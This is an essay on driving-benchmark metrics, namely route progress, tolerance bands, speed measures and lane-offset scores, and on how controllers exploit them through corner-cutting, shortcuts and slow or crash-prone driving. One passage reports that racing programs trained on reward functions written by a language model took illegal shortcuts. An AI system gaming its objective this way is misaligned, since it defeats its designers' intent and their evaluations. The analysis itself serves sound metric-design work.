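Checkpoints divide the course into sections that the car must drive through in order. *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them for a model vehicle. If the vehicle enters the wrong section, the run ends with a penalty of 10 points, the same as for leaving the track. This blocks the jump between the two straights, since the car would skip the sections in between. It does little to prevent ordinary corner-cutting, because a car can cut a bend that lies entirely within one section. Placing checkpoints closer together helps, provided they are no wider than the road.

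A cap limits how much progress one reading can add. A car with a top speed of 20 m/s can't move more than 2 m in a tenth of a second, so a jump of 231 m between two such readings must be an error or a shortcut. If the software simply reduces the jump to 2 m, the car can wait on the second straight while its measured progress rises by 2 m per reading, and it gets credit for the full 231 m after about 12 seconds. Rejecting the jump avoids this, as does searching for the closest piece of centreline only near the car's previous position. With either method, though, a car that follows the track but loses its GPS signal for a few seconds may reappear too far ahead to get any further credit.

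A tolerance band gives credit only while the car is within a certain distance b of the centreline. It also limits how much a car can gain from corner-cutting, provided the projection doesn't jump:

greatest distance saved = b × (sum of all the angles)

On the example route, a car can save up to 50 m with a 4 m band and up to 12.6 m with a 1 m band. A narrower band prevents more cutting but also rejects more legitimate driving. AlpaSim's 4 m limit lets a car drive one ordinary lane away from the human driver's path, but not two.

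CARLA's limit is much wider. Its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* ends a route only when the car is more than 30 m from it. On the 90-degree bend above, a car could leave the road almost 40 m early and rejoin it almost 40 m late without exceeding that limit. CARLA therefore also penalises driving off the road. In both version 1.0 and the later *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the share of the route driven off-road reduces the score by as much as the progress raised it. Those metres then add nothing to the score, but the car may still reach the next part of the route sooner.

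### A cone course for general-purpose AI models

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) combined a band and a cap in a test with a real car. General-purpose AI models, the kind used for chatting and programming, controlled the steering and speed of a 2022 Toyota Corolla in an empty car park. They received camera images, and a safety driver kept a foot over the brake. The car could keep moving while a model was processing. The course was a roughly U-shaped corridor of cones, 127 m long from the start to the finish zone, and each model had up to three attempts.

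The main measure was furthest progress divided by the 127 m length. Progress paused whenever the car was more than 4 m from the centreline, and each GPS reading could add at most 20 m. Stopping or driving the wrong way earned nothing. The car also couldn't gain by cutting across from one arm of the U to the other, because the arms were about 27 m apart and the jump would have exceeded the cap.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
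|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% |

In its successful attempt, GPT-6 Astra drove 134.7 m, including the parking manoeuvre at the end. It scored 100% of 127 m because extra distance doesn't count.

Its first attempt shows how much the width of the band can matter. The car swung up to 5.4 m wide, recovered and carried on to about the halfway point. It scored 49%, or 62 m, with a 4 m band, but would have scored only 17%, or 22 m, with a 3 m band. The car may have been outside the narrower band for more than 20 m of the course, in which case the cap would have blocked the jump when it returned, or it may never have come back within 3 m.

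The 49% fairly describes how far the car got, while the 17% is closer to how far it got before its first serious mistake. A one-metre difference in the width of the band is not much larger than the uncertainty in the data, because the GPS positions had a typical reported accuracy of 0.9 m and the team inferred the centreline from the visible cones. Ramabadran and colleagues checked bands from 4 m to 6 m and found that the ranking of the models stayed the same, which is more informative than a result for a single width.

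One metre of GPS error is about 0.8% of the course, so Grok 4.6's scores of 10% and 11% are practically equal. The gap between 11% and 45% is far too large for GPS error to explain. But each model had only one conversation, and its attempts built on each other, so the table is weak evidence of how the models would rank if the team repeated the test.

### Penalties for leaving the track

Race organisers have long dealt with corner-cutting by setting track limits and penalising drivers who exceed them. Sony's racing programs learned under a similar rule. Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, trained a program that saw the track through a camera view and beat the fastest human lap times in three settings, each with more than 130,000 players. Its reward for each step was progress along the centreline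 minus several penalties. Two of them concern the edge of the track:

off-course penalty = λ₁ × (time off course during the step) × speed

wall penalty = λ₂ × (time touching a wall during the step) × speed

The car is off course when at least three of its tyres are outside the track limits. The off-course penalty prevents the program from gaining time by cutting corners. The wall penalty prevents it from bouncing off walls to change direction quickly, which can be faster than braking for a bend. (The earlier program of Fuchs and colleagues ground along the walls in sharp bends until they added a wall penalty that grew with the square of the speed.)

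Time multiplied by speed is distance, so the off-course penalty is λ₁ points for every metre that the car drives off the track. This makes it possible to estimate how large λ₁ has to be. If progress is worth one point per metre, a car on the centreline earns 1 point per metre driven, and a car cutting the bend earns R / (R − d) − λ₁. At equal speeds, cutting stops paying when

λ₁ > d / (R − d)

For the 20 m bend, the weight must therefore be at least 0.33 to deter a cut of 5 m, and at least 1 to deter a cut of 10 m. A wider line through the bend often allows a higher speed as well, so the weight should be larger in practice. For the jump between the two straights, where a car is credited with 231 m of progress for crossing 20 m of grass, the weight would have to be more than 10. A penalty that large would make the program very cautious near the edge of the track, so a cap on jumps is a better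 solution.

Multiplying by speed also reduces the penalty for a slow excursion. A car that slides off the track and crawls back for three seconds at 2 m/s is penalised for 6 m, while one that cuts across the grass for three seconds at 50 m/s is penalised for 150 m. This difference seems right, because the first car has lost time and the second has gained it.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), also based on Gran Turismo, instead counts each time any tyre leaves the track surface. Under that rule, a car that brushes the edge ten times has ten times as many violations as a car that crosses the whole infield once. The count shows how precisely a car drives, but time or distance off the track is a better measure of how much it could have gained by leaving it.

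Sony kept both penalties in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025), which also includes terms for overtaking and for collisions with other cars.

Shortcuts also reappeared when researchers had a language model write the reward functions. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave the model a one-sentence instruction to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. They had planned to judge the resulting programs by finishing position and time spent touching other cars, but some programs took illegal shortcuts, so they added time off the course to the evaluation. Any program that spent more time off the course or touching other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy versions counted as finishing last.

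All ten final programs stayed within the limits when humans gave feedback between rounds, but only three of ten did when a language model gave it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds favour GT Sophy, which passes by definition. Even so, the result suggests that finishing position alone would have been a poor measure, because it would have rewarded the programs that broke the rules.

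### When a tight line is legitimate

In racing, the centreline is used only to measure progress. Drivers may use the full width of the track, and a good lap involves staying close to the inside of a bend at some point. *Race to Recovery* (2026) trains a simulated scale-model car with a reward for progress along the centreline and a penalty for leaving the track, which also ends the run. The controller is given no line or driving style and works these out by trial and error. It learns to drift through corners, which is the fastest technique on a slippery surface. Sony AI counts the kerbs as part of the track, and its GT Sophy controller uses as much of them as it can.

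Most of the gain from a good racing line comes from speed, and relatively little from the shorter distance. The tyres can supply only a certain sideways acceleration a, so the highest speed on an arc of radius R is

v = √(a × R)

With a = 10 m/s², a car can take the 20 m bend at 14.1 m/s. If it stays 0.8 m inside the centreline all the way round, its path is 4% shorter but tighter, so it has to slow down slightly and saves only 2% of the time. If the car can move 3 m to either side of the centreline, it can approach on the outside, touch the inside at the middle of the bend and run out to the outside again. On a 90-degree bend, this line is an arc with a radius of about 37 m, which the car can take at 19 m/s. A score that rewards this line is working properly, since the aim is to get round the track as quickly as the rules allow.

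Requiring a particular racing line would also be a mistake. Ghisi and colleagues compared two methods of training a simulated superbike rider and recorded each rider's average distance from the ideal line. After the full training, the faster rider lapped Barcelona in 1:30.75 on average, against 1:31.32 for the other. It was slightly further from the ideal line (3.15 m against 2.89 m) but spent about half as much time off the track. Two riders on one circuit are too few to be conclusive, but here checking track limits was more useful than measuring distance from the ideal line.

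Drivers on a public road aren't meant to use the full width of the lane. Inside's line saves one second in 99 but leaves only 5 cm between the car and the lane marking, and in some bends oncoming traffic is on the other side of that marking. Any tolerance band wide enough for normal driving would allow this line, and an off-road penalty wouldn't apply because the car never crosses the edge of the road. Detecting the line requires a separate measure of the car's position in the lane.

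## Measuring time efficiency

Route completion shows how far a car got but not how long it took. A car that crawls along the whole route gets the same 100% as Steady, provided the time limit is generous enough. Most evaluations therefore also include a measure of speed, usually one of these four:

- **Progress per second** is progress along the centreline divided by the time taken.
- **Lap time**, or completion time on an open route, is the time a car needs for the whole course.
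- **Average speed** is the distance the car drives, as an odometer would record it, divided by the time taken.
- **Speed relative to traffic** is the car's speed as a percentage of the average speed of nearby vehicles.

The last column of the table assumes that the other traffic moves at 10 m/s.

| Controller | Progress per second | Completion time | Average speed | Speed relative to traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
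| Hasty | 20 m/s | 50 s (60 runs) | 20 m/s | 200% |
| Inside | 10.1 m/s | 99 s | 10 m/s | 100% |
| Steady | 10 m/s | 100 s | 10 m/s | 100% |
| Parked | 0 m/s | none | 0 m/s | 0% |

Inside drives no faster than Steady, but it gets credit for 1,000 m of progress after driving only 990 m. Ranking by average speed removes this advantage, but a car driving in circles at 15 m/s would then outrank Steady.

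Averaging the speeds of separate runs can also rank controllers wrongly. Suppose a controller drives the 1,000 m route once in 50 s and once in 200 s. Its speeds of 20 m/s and 5 m/s average 12.5 m/s, but it has covered 2,000 m in 250 s, which is 8 m/s. Steady needs only 200 s for the same two runs, yet averaging the speeds of the runs would rank it lower. Dividing total progress by total time avoids this error.

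### A crash stops the clock

Hasty ranks first on all four measures, although 40 of its 100 runs end in a crash. In each of those runs it covers 500 m in 25 s, which is 20 m/s, the same average speed as in the runs it finishes. Distance and time both stop counting at the crash, so the ratio stays the same, and Hasty would still score 20 m/s if it crashed every time.

On a road with fast and slow parts, crashing can even raise the average speed, because the crashed cars never reach the slow part. Suppose Hasty drove the first half of a 1,000 m route at 20 m/s and the second half, through a town, at 5 m/s. A complete run would take 125 s, an average of 8 m/s. If 40 of 100 cars crashed just before the town, the 100 runs would cover 80,000 m in 8,500 s, an average of 9.4 m/s.

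A simple fix is to use only the completion times of finished runs, as race results do, but this leaves out the crashes. Hasty scores 50 s against Steady's 100 s, and Hasty would still score 50 s if only one of its 100 runs had finished.

Counting only finished runs also favours controllers that fail when driving is slow. If half the runs are in light traffic and take 100 s, and the other half are in heavy traffic and take 150 s, a controller that finishes them all averages 125 s. A controller that drives at the same speeds but crashes whenever traffic is heavy averages 100 s. Comparing two controllers only on the runs that both finished removes this bias, but it does not measure crashes, so it needs a collision-free rate or completion rate beside it.

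Another fix is to count every failed run as taking the full time limit, here 200 s. Hasty's total time then becomes 60 × 50 + 40 × 200 = 11,000 s.

| Calculation | Hasty | Inside | Steady | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress per second, time as logged | 20 m/s | 10.1 m/s | 10 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Failed runs charged 200 s | 7.3 m/s | 10.1 m/s | 10 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Failed runs charged 200 s and credited with no progress | 5.5 m/s | 10.1 m/s | 10 m/s | 0 m/s |

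Hasty now ranks below Steady, but only because the time limit happens to be long enough. Each crash adds 175 s to Hasty's time, the difference between the 25 s it drove and the 200 s limit. With a limit of 125 s, Hasty would tie with Steady at 10 m/s, and with any shorter limit it would rank above Steady. A designer who chooses the time limit therefore also sets the penalty for a crash, perhaps without noticing.

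The crash rate matters in the same way. With the 200 s limit, a version of Hasty that crashed in 20 runs out of 100 would score 11.25 m/s and rank first, although nobody would accept a car that crashes that often. Penalising failed runs is a sensible way to make crashes count against a controller, but it can't replace a separate safety measure. It also doesn't stop Inside from beating Steady by 1%.

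### Learn-to-Race

Herman, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Learn-to-Race*, introduced a simulated racing benchmark whose results show how misleading the time of an unfinished run can be. An attempt consists of three laps from a standing start and fails if two wheels leave the drivable area. The benchmark has seven measures:

- the share of the three laps completed
- the duration, defined as the time the car took to reach its furthest point
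- the "average adjusted track speed"
- the average distance from the centreline
- "trajectory admissibility", which concerns track limits
- "trajectory efficiency", the curvature of the track divided by the curvature of the car's path
- the smoothness of the car's acceleration

The speed measure is adjusted for environmental conditions. Herman and colleagues mention wheel slip and weather as possible factors to include as the task matures, but give no formula.

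They list a shorter duration as better. On the test track, a model of the North Road circuit at Las Vegas Motor Speedway, they compared human experts with a conventional controller that followed the centreline at a preset speed, a program trained by reinforcement learning, and a program that chose its actions at random. The last column below is the duration divided by the share completed, a rough estimate of how long all three laps would have taken at the same pace.

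| Driver | Share completed | Duration | Average speed | Estimated time for three laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | 176.2 s | 114.2 km/h | 176 s |
| Conventional controller | 69.5% | 353.2 s | 40.5 km/h | 508 s |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 109.9 s | 22.1 km/h | 931 s |
| Random actions | 1.0% | 21.9 s | 9.2 km/h | 2,190 s |

The random program ranks first on duration alone, followed by the reinforcement-learning program, which had learned to stop about a third of the way round the first lap to avoid leaving the track. Dividing duration by the share completed puts the four programs in a sensible order, as does using average speed. Neither correction would expose a fast but unreliable program like Hasty, but none of these four fits that description.

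Learn-to-Race's *Task Overview* does warn that an unfinished run distorts another measure, trajectory efficiency, because the calculation uses the whole track while the car may have missed the sharpest bends. The conventional controller scored 1.07 at Las Vegas, almost as high as the human experts' 1.09, without completing the course. The guide also restricts lap times to completed laps and requires a program to finish at least one lap in a practice session before the official test.

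Trajectory admissibility deals with cutting corners:

α = 1 − √(t_u / t_e)

Here t_u is the time the car spends with exactly one wheel outside the drivable area, and t_e is the length of the whole attempt. Because of the square root, the first moments outside lower the score the most. A car that spends 1% of the attempt with one wheel outside scores 0.90, and one that spends 4% scores 0.80.

The human experts scored 0.88 at Las Vegas, which corresponds to about 2.5 s out of 176 s. Herman and colleagues explain that the experts' fast lines often cut corners, with the wheels nearly outside the drivable area. A slower driver with the same 2.5 s would have scored higher, reaching 0.92 in an attempt lasting twice as long, because t_e is in the denominator.

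### When slowness improves the score

Any measure that divides failures by time has this weakness. An influential example comes from Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, who trained a neural network at NVIDIA to steer a car from camera images. They tested it first in a simulator built from recorded videos of about 100 miles of driving in New Jersey. Whenever the simulated car was more than one metre from the centre of its lane, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back. The result was a percentage called autonomy:

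autonomy = (1 − number of interventions × 6 s / elapsed time) × 100

The six seconds are the estimated time a person would need to take over, re-centre the car and switch the system back on. Ten interventions in 600 s therefore give an autonomy of 90%.

Now suppose the car drives the same road at half the speed and needs the same ten interventions. The elapsed time doubles to 1,200 s and the score rises to 95%. At a quarter of the speed it would be 97.5%. With k interventions per metre and a speed of v metres per second, the formula becomes

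autonomy = (1 − 6 × k × v) × 100

so the loss is proportional to speed. Parked would score 100%. Hasty, with one intervention for each of its 40 crashes in 4,000 s, would score 94%, which hardly suggests a car that fails to complete two trips in five.

Bojarski and colleagues' network could not gain from this, because it controlled only the steering. *AutoDRIVE* (2022) applied the formula to a simulated vehicle, with lap time as the elapsed time, and its network also controlled only the steering. The throttle stayed fully open, and the vehicle scored 100%. The problem arises when a controller also chooses its own speed, or when someone compares two controllers that drive at different speeds.

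The fixed six seconds also make the percentage hard to compare between courses. A single intervention would lower it by 20 points on a 30-second lap, but by only one point on a ten-minute drive. More than one intervention every six seconds would make the percentage negative.

In their road tests, Bojarski and colleagues measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It was about 98% on a typical drive. Unlike the simulated percentage, which assumes each takeover lasts six seconds, this figure depends on how long the real takeovers lasted.

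Interventions per kilometre would be a better measure in both settings, because a car that makes the same errors on the same road at half the speed gets the same result. The number will still fall if driving slowly gives the car time to correct its errors, but that is a real improvement in its driving.

### Minimum-speed penalties in CARLA

A score can also favour slow driving by leaving time out. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) states that the first CARLA leaderboard had no penalty for slow driving, and that pedestrians became irrelevant because the cars were so slow. This is plausible because a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s but only 1.6 m from 4 m/s, so a slow car can avoid most collisions without anticipating anything.

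The original PlanT planner received the exact positions of surrounding objects from the simulator. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that it matched the expert program's performance on that leaderboard, although it drove unnaturally slowly, ignored pedestrians and did not obey stop signs. A planner could therefore score well while driving in a way that would be unacceptable on a real street. Jia and colleagues similarly argue that the heavy infraction penalties in CARLA's driving score encourage overcautious driving.

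CARLA later added a minimum-speed rule, described in *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*. The rule compares the car's speed with that of nearby vehicles each time the car completes a quarter of the route. If the car is too slow, its score is multiplied by a factor that depends on the speed difference and can be as low as 0.7. A car that gets the full penalty in all four quarters keeps 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of its score.

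Version 2.1 of the CARLA leaderboard instead adds up penalty points, including up to 0.4 per quarter and the points for other infractions, and divides the score by one plus the total.

| Quarters with the full speed penalty | Share of score kept, version 2.0 | Share of score kept, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 71% |
| 2 | 49% | 56% |
| 4 | 24% | 38% |

One slow quarter costs about the same in both versions, but persistent slowness is now cheaper.

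Unlike a fixed minimum speed, a standard based on surrounding traffic doesn't penalise a car for moving slowly in a queue. However, the standard is only as good as the simulated traffic. If the other cars drive too fast for the conditions, a car driving at an appropriate speed loses points.

The rule also applies only if the car completes a quarter of the route, so a car that stops for good after 24% never triggers it. Other rules have to cover that case, such as CARLA's rule that ends the run if the controller takes no action for 180 s. Some traffic situations could otherwise block a car indefinitely, so CARLA clears the way after four minutes and applies a separate penalty.

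### Efficiency in Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive also runs in CARLA but reports speed separately. Its Efficiency metric is the car's speed as a percentage of nearby traffic's speed, averaged over checkpoints along the route. A car that outpaces the traffic scores above 100.

The figure helps identify cars that drive too slowly, but a higher value is not always better. With traffic at 10 m/s, Steady would score 100 and Hasty 200, so a table sorted by Efficiency would put the reckless car first. An average can also hide erratic driving. A car that passes half the checkpoints at 150% of traffic speed and the other half at 50% gets the same 100 as one that matches traffic throughout. A value close to 100 is probably the best sign for ordinary driving, although a car can reasonably exceed it when overtaking a slow truck.

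Separating speed from the driving score also changes the driving score itself. Wang and colleagues describe two protocols for scoring the same routes: CARLA's includes minimum-speed penalties in the driving score, while Bench2Drive's moves them into Efficiency and relaxes the time limit. The controller Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under CARLA's protocol and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's. This eight-point difference comes from the scoring rules and is larger than many of the gaps between published controllers.

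The choice of protocol may also affect rankings. In the results Wang and colleagues collected, VAD is slightly ahead of UniAD under CARLA's protocol but behind it under Bench2Drive's.

| Controller | Driving score, CARLA protocol | Driving score, Bench2Drive protocol |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 |
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 59.95 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 |

The first two are so close that random variation between repeats could explain the reversal. Even so, a Bench2Drive driving score is hard to interpret unless the paper names the protocol.

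The two protocols are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues found that SafeDrive, a particularly cautious controller, ranked third of eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, and they attribute the drop to penalties for slow driving and time-outs. Time-outs might explain it, but slow-driving penalties can't, because they used scores from Bench2Drive's own protocol, which they describe as keeping slow driving out of the driving score.

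### Ego progress in NAVSIM

NAVSIM has a measure called ego progress ("ego" is the usual term for the tested car). It sounds like a measure of distance, but since every NAVSIM test lasts four seconds, it is speed under another name. The benchmark compares the car's progress with that of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that knows the exact positions of everything around it:

ego progress = smaller of 1 and (progress of the car / progress of the planner)

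If the planner covers 40 m in four seconds, an average of 10 m/s, a car that covers 30 m in the same time scores 75%. Steady, Inside and Hasty all score 100%, and Parked scores 0%. Because the score is capped, Hasty is neither rewarded nor penalised for driving twice as fast as the planner.

Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, list the following results, where DrivoR is their own model:

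| Driver | Ego progress |
|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner | 99.9 |
| DrivoR, trained with extra synthetic data | 91.6 |
| DriveSuprim | 91.3 |
| Recorded human driver | 87.5 |
| Small network without cameras | 62.8 |

DriveSuprim and DrivoR beat the human drivers on this measure, which means only that they kept closer to the planner's pace. The humans may have had good reasons to go more slowly, such as a pedestrian who looked about to cross. The humans scored 100 on at-fault collisions, staying on the road and time-to-collision, partly because NAVSIM's designers had removed scenes in which the human scored badly. Their total was 94.8 out of 100, so almost all of the missing 5.2 points came from ego progress, which makes up five twelfths of the weighted part of NAVSIM's main score.

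The planner's speed is also a questionable standard. In the same results, the planner scored 94.6 on at-fault collisions and 89.9 on time-to-collision, well below the humans on both. A controller that slows down to avoid one of the planner's mistakes gets a lower ego progress score.

Still, the measure is useful at the lower end. Without it, a car could do well on NAVSIM by braking in every scene, and poor controllers do get low values, as the network without cameras did. Differences above the human level are much harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that ego progress correlated with good closed-loop results across eight controllers, but most of those controllers were slower than the human drivers.

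### Matching a human or a request

Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *StyleDrive*, criticise ego progress for giving full marks to any car that gets further than the planner, however aggressively it accelerates. They replace the planner with the human driver in the recording and penalise deviations in both directions:

score = larger of 0 and 1 − 1.2 × ((d_car − d_human) / Ref)²

Here d_car and d_human are the distances covered in four seconds. Ref is a tolerance that grows with the human's distance, from 3 m if the human covered less than 10 m to 7 m if the human covered 40 m or more.

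If the human covers 40 m, Steady scores 100% and both Hasty and Parked score 0%. Unlike the original measure, the formula also works when the right action is to wait. If the human waits at a red light, a car that also waits scores 100%.

The new measure is strict. With a tolerance of 7 m, the score reaches zero at a difference of 6.4 m, so a car that averages 11.6 m/s where the human averaged 10 m/s scores zero. The tolerance also increases in steps, so the score jumps at the boundaries. A car that drives 2.7 m further than the human scores 3% if the human covered 9.9 m, but 65% if the human covered 10 m.

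Hao and colleagues report that the gap between the best and worst of three models grew from 3.3 points with the original ego progress to 7.6 points with their version. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to driving style. However, a wider spread alone doesn't show that a measure is better, and three models is a very small sample.

Hao and colleagues also tested a model that could drive in an aggressive, normal or conservative style on request. They had labelled each recording with one of these styles, and the model scored 84.8 when it used the labelled style. It still scored 84.0 when told to drive aggressively in every recording, but only 81.4 when told to drive conservatively in every recording. Either the model's aggressive style was fairly mild or the measure still barely penalises haste.

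A scene rarely has one correct speed. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) compares two expert programs that researchers use to produce training data in CARLA. In a scenario that required hard braking, the two programs braked at clearly different points on the same road. One repeated its speeds exactly in three attempts, while the other's speeds varied by about 3 m/s between attempts. A measure based on a single recording would penalise at least one of these experts.

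The Bench2Drive-Speed benchmark avoids the problem by giving the controller a desired speed at every step on 48 routes. Its Speed-Adherence score measures how closely the car follows that speed. If the desired speed is 10 m/s, Steady matches it exactly, while Hasty drives 10 m/s too fast and Parked is 10 m/s too slow. A car must sometimes ignore the desired speed, for example at a red light, so the benchmark also keeps the usual penalties for infractions.

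Aghajanzadeh and colleagues report a Speed-Adherence score of 82.5 for their own system, CLAP-AD, 12.9 points above the strongest earlier controller. The comparison is uneven because some of the other controllers can't accept a speed request, so their scores measure only how often their usual speed happened to match the requested one.

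## Measuring position on the road

Inside, the corner-cutter of the example, does at least as well as Steady on every measure so far, although it takes every bend 5 cm from the lane marking. Counting lane-marking crossings doesn't distinguish them either, because Inside never crosses a marking. Only measures of the car's position within its lane show the difference.

### Definitions

Most such measures start from the lateral offset e, the sideways distance between the vehicle's centre and the centreline, which is positive here if the car is to the left. The software gets it from the same projection as progress. For a car at X beside a piece of centreline from P to Q,

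e = [(Q − P) × (X − P)] / |Q − P|

where (a, b) × (c, d) means a × d − b × c. The table assumes that the example route consists entirely of bends. If half of it were straight and Inside drove the straights in the middle of the lane, its mean absolute offset would drop to 0.4 m, but its largest offset would still be 0.8 m.

| Measure | Definition | Steady | Inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute offset | Average size of e, ignoring its sign | 0 m | 0.8 m |
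| Largest offset | Greatest size of e during the run | 0 m | 0.8 m |
| Time near the centre | Share of time within 0.3 m of the centreline | 100% | 0% |
| Smallest clearance | Shortest distance from the car's side to a lane marking | 0.85 m | 0.05 m |
| Heading error | Angle between the car and the centreline | 0° | 0° |
| Lane crossings per km | Times a wheel crosses a marking, divided by distance | 0 | 0 |
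| Drivable-area compliance | Whether the whole car stays on lanes, junctions and parking areas | Pass | Pass |

Only the first four measures distinguish between the two controllers. Drivable-area compliance is the most lenient, since the oncoming lane is also drivable. nuPlan therefore has a separate check for driving in the correct direction.

These measures cannot replace the earlier ones. Parked gets a perfect score for standing still in the middle of its lane, and Hasty gets one too if it stays in the centre until it crashes.

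Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, report the smallest clearance for each run, calculated as

clearance = ½ × (lane width − car width) − |e|

This measure improves on the offset because it accounts for the car's size. A lorry 2.5 m wide has only 0.5 m on each side in the example lane, so an offset of 0.4 m is much more serious for the lorry than for the car. The formula ignores the car's heading, although the controller's safety limits include it. When a car turns relative to the lane, its corners swing outwards. If Inside's car is 4.5 m long, a heading error of 1.3 degrees is enough to put a corner on the marking.

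### How averages mislead

The mean absolute offset is the most common of these measures, but very different runs can have the same value. Each run in the table has a mean absolute offset of 0.4 m.

| Run | Signed mean | Standard deviation of e | Largest offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m to the left throughout | 0.4 m | 0 m | 0.4 m |
| Centred for 90% of the time, 4 m to the left for 10% | 0.4 m | 1.2 m | 4 m |
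| 0.4 m to the left for half the time, 0.4 m to the right for the other half | 0 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |

The first car is slightly off-centre but safe. The second spends a tenth of its time completely outside its lane. The third weaves, and its signed mean is zero because its left and right offsets cancel out. Inside's signed mean is also zero if the left and right bends are equally long. The largest offset identifies the second car but doesn't distinguish the first from the third. The standard deviation separates all three, which is why researchers who study drunk or tired drivers commonly use it.

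The mean offset over time also falls whenever the car stands still in the middle of its lane. If Inside waited there at a red light for 99 s, as long as it takes to drive the route, its mean offset would halve. Averaging over distance avoids this.

A car that leaves its lane can have a lower mean offset than one that stays in it, if leaving the lane ends the run. Yang and colleagues tested three controllers in CARLA on a snow-covered road without other traffic, with 18 runs each. Two of the controllers made no allowance for the slippery surface and left the lane in 12 runs. The third used a vision-language model to recognise the snow in camera images, slowed down for the bends and completed all 18 runs. Its mean offset was 0.20 m, against roughly 0.05 m for the other two. Yang and colleagues explain that the failed runs ended before the harder parts of the route, so they contributed mostly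 easy driving to the average.

The smallest clearance ranked the controllers correctly. It averaged 0.18 m for the successful controller and −0.07 m and −0.14 m for the others, where a negative value means the car crossed the edge of the lane. But this measure is also averaged over runs, which can hide failures. In a second test on snow, a vehicle ahead braked suddenly. One of the controllers that assumed normal grip had an average smallest clearance of +0.08 m, although it failed in half of its runs, mainly by sliding out of the lane. The share of runs with negative clearance would have been more informative.

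### Equal success, different lane keeping

In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) show how much a success rate can leave out. They trained several versions of a controller to follow roads in a rural CARLA town without other traffic. One had a dense reward, which gave feedback at every step and included penalties for heading error and distance from the lane centre. Another had a sparse reward, given only for reaching the goal without a collision. Because such successes are rare early in training, this version also used hindsight experience replay, which treats places the car did reach as if they had been its goals.

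| Reward and routes | Success | Collisions per km | Lane crossings per km | Mean absolute offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, training routes | 70% | 2.6 | 26 | 0.08 m |
| Sparse with replay, training routes | 66% | 0.5 | 159 | 0.39 m |
| Dense, new routes | 40% | 10.0 | 69 | 0.82 m |
| Sparse with replay, new routes | 46% | 16.9 | 168 | 0.71 m |

On the training routes, the two controllers' success rates were too close to separate them, and the sparse-reward version had fewer collisions. But it crossed lane markings six times as often and drove five times as far off-centre. Measured only by success and collisions, it would have looked as good as the other version or better.

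On the new routes, the sparse-reward version had the smaller mean offset but more than twice as many lane crossings, so the two position measures rank the versions differently. This is probably because a car can drive in the wrong place for a long time after a single crossing, while one that wobbles along a marking crosses it repeatedly. The size of the difference in crossings is uncertain because the dense-reward version's count varied widely between three training repeats.

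A third version combined the sparse reward with a model of the environment learned under the dense reward. It did best on the training routes, with 92% success and a mean offset of 0.07 m, even though the sparse reward did not include lane position, so a controller can keep its lane well without being directly rewarded for it.

### Distance from the nearest lane

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, present BehaviorBench, a benchmark that reports position separately from success. It takes the starting positions of vehicles from real traffic recordings and lets the tested controller drive among simulated vehicles. Its centring score is

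centring = 1 − (mean distance to the closest lane centreline) / 2 m

with a minimum of zero. Steady would score 100% and Inside 60%. An alignment score gives the share of time in which the car's heading is within 15 degrees of the lane's direction.

The results below are for 1,000 difficult scenes with rule-based traffic. The distances in the third column are approximate and derived from the centring scores. The Intelligent Driver Model is a simple rule-based program that follows a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. SMART learned to imitate recorded traffic. The self-play controller trained in traffic made up of copies of itself, with rewards only for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

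| Controller | Centring | Mean distance | Alignment | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 97% | 0.06 m | 96% | 1.1% | 15% |
| PDM-Closed | 96% | 0.08 m | 96% | 0.7% | 25% |
| SMART | 83% | 0.34 m | 91% | 5.0% | 34% |
| Self-play | 63% | 0.73 m | 69% | 0.4% | 80% |

The self-play controller was almost as far off-centre as Inside, but it left the road less often than the other three. A benchmark that measured only road departures would have missed its poor lane keeping. But ranking by centring would reverse the ranking by goals reached, and would put first a program that reached its goal in only 15% of scenes.

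The distance is measured to the closest centreline, so a car in the middle of the wrong lane gets full marks. If the neighbouring lane is also 3.5 m wide, a car 4 m from its own centreline is only 0.5 m from the next one. The run that spent 10% of its time 4 m off-centre would therefore score 97.5%, while the harmless constant offset of 0.4 m would score 80%. The 15-degree limit is also generous. A car pointing 14 degrees away from the lane direction at 10 m/s moves sideways at 2.4 m/s and would cross the marking within about 0.4 s of leaving the centre.

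### Distance from a human driver's path

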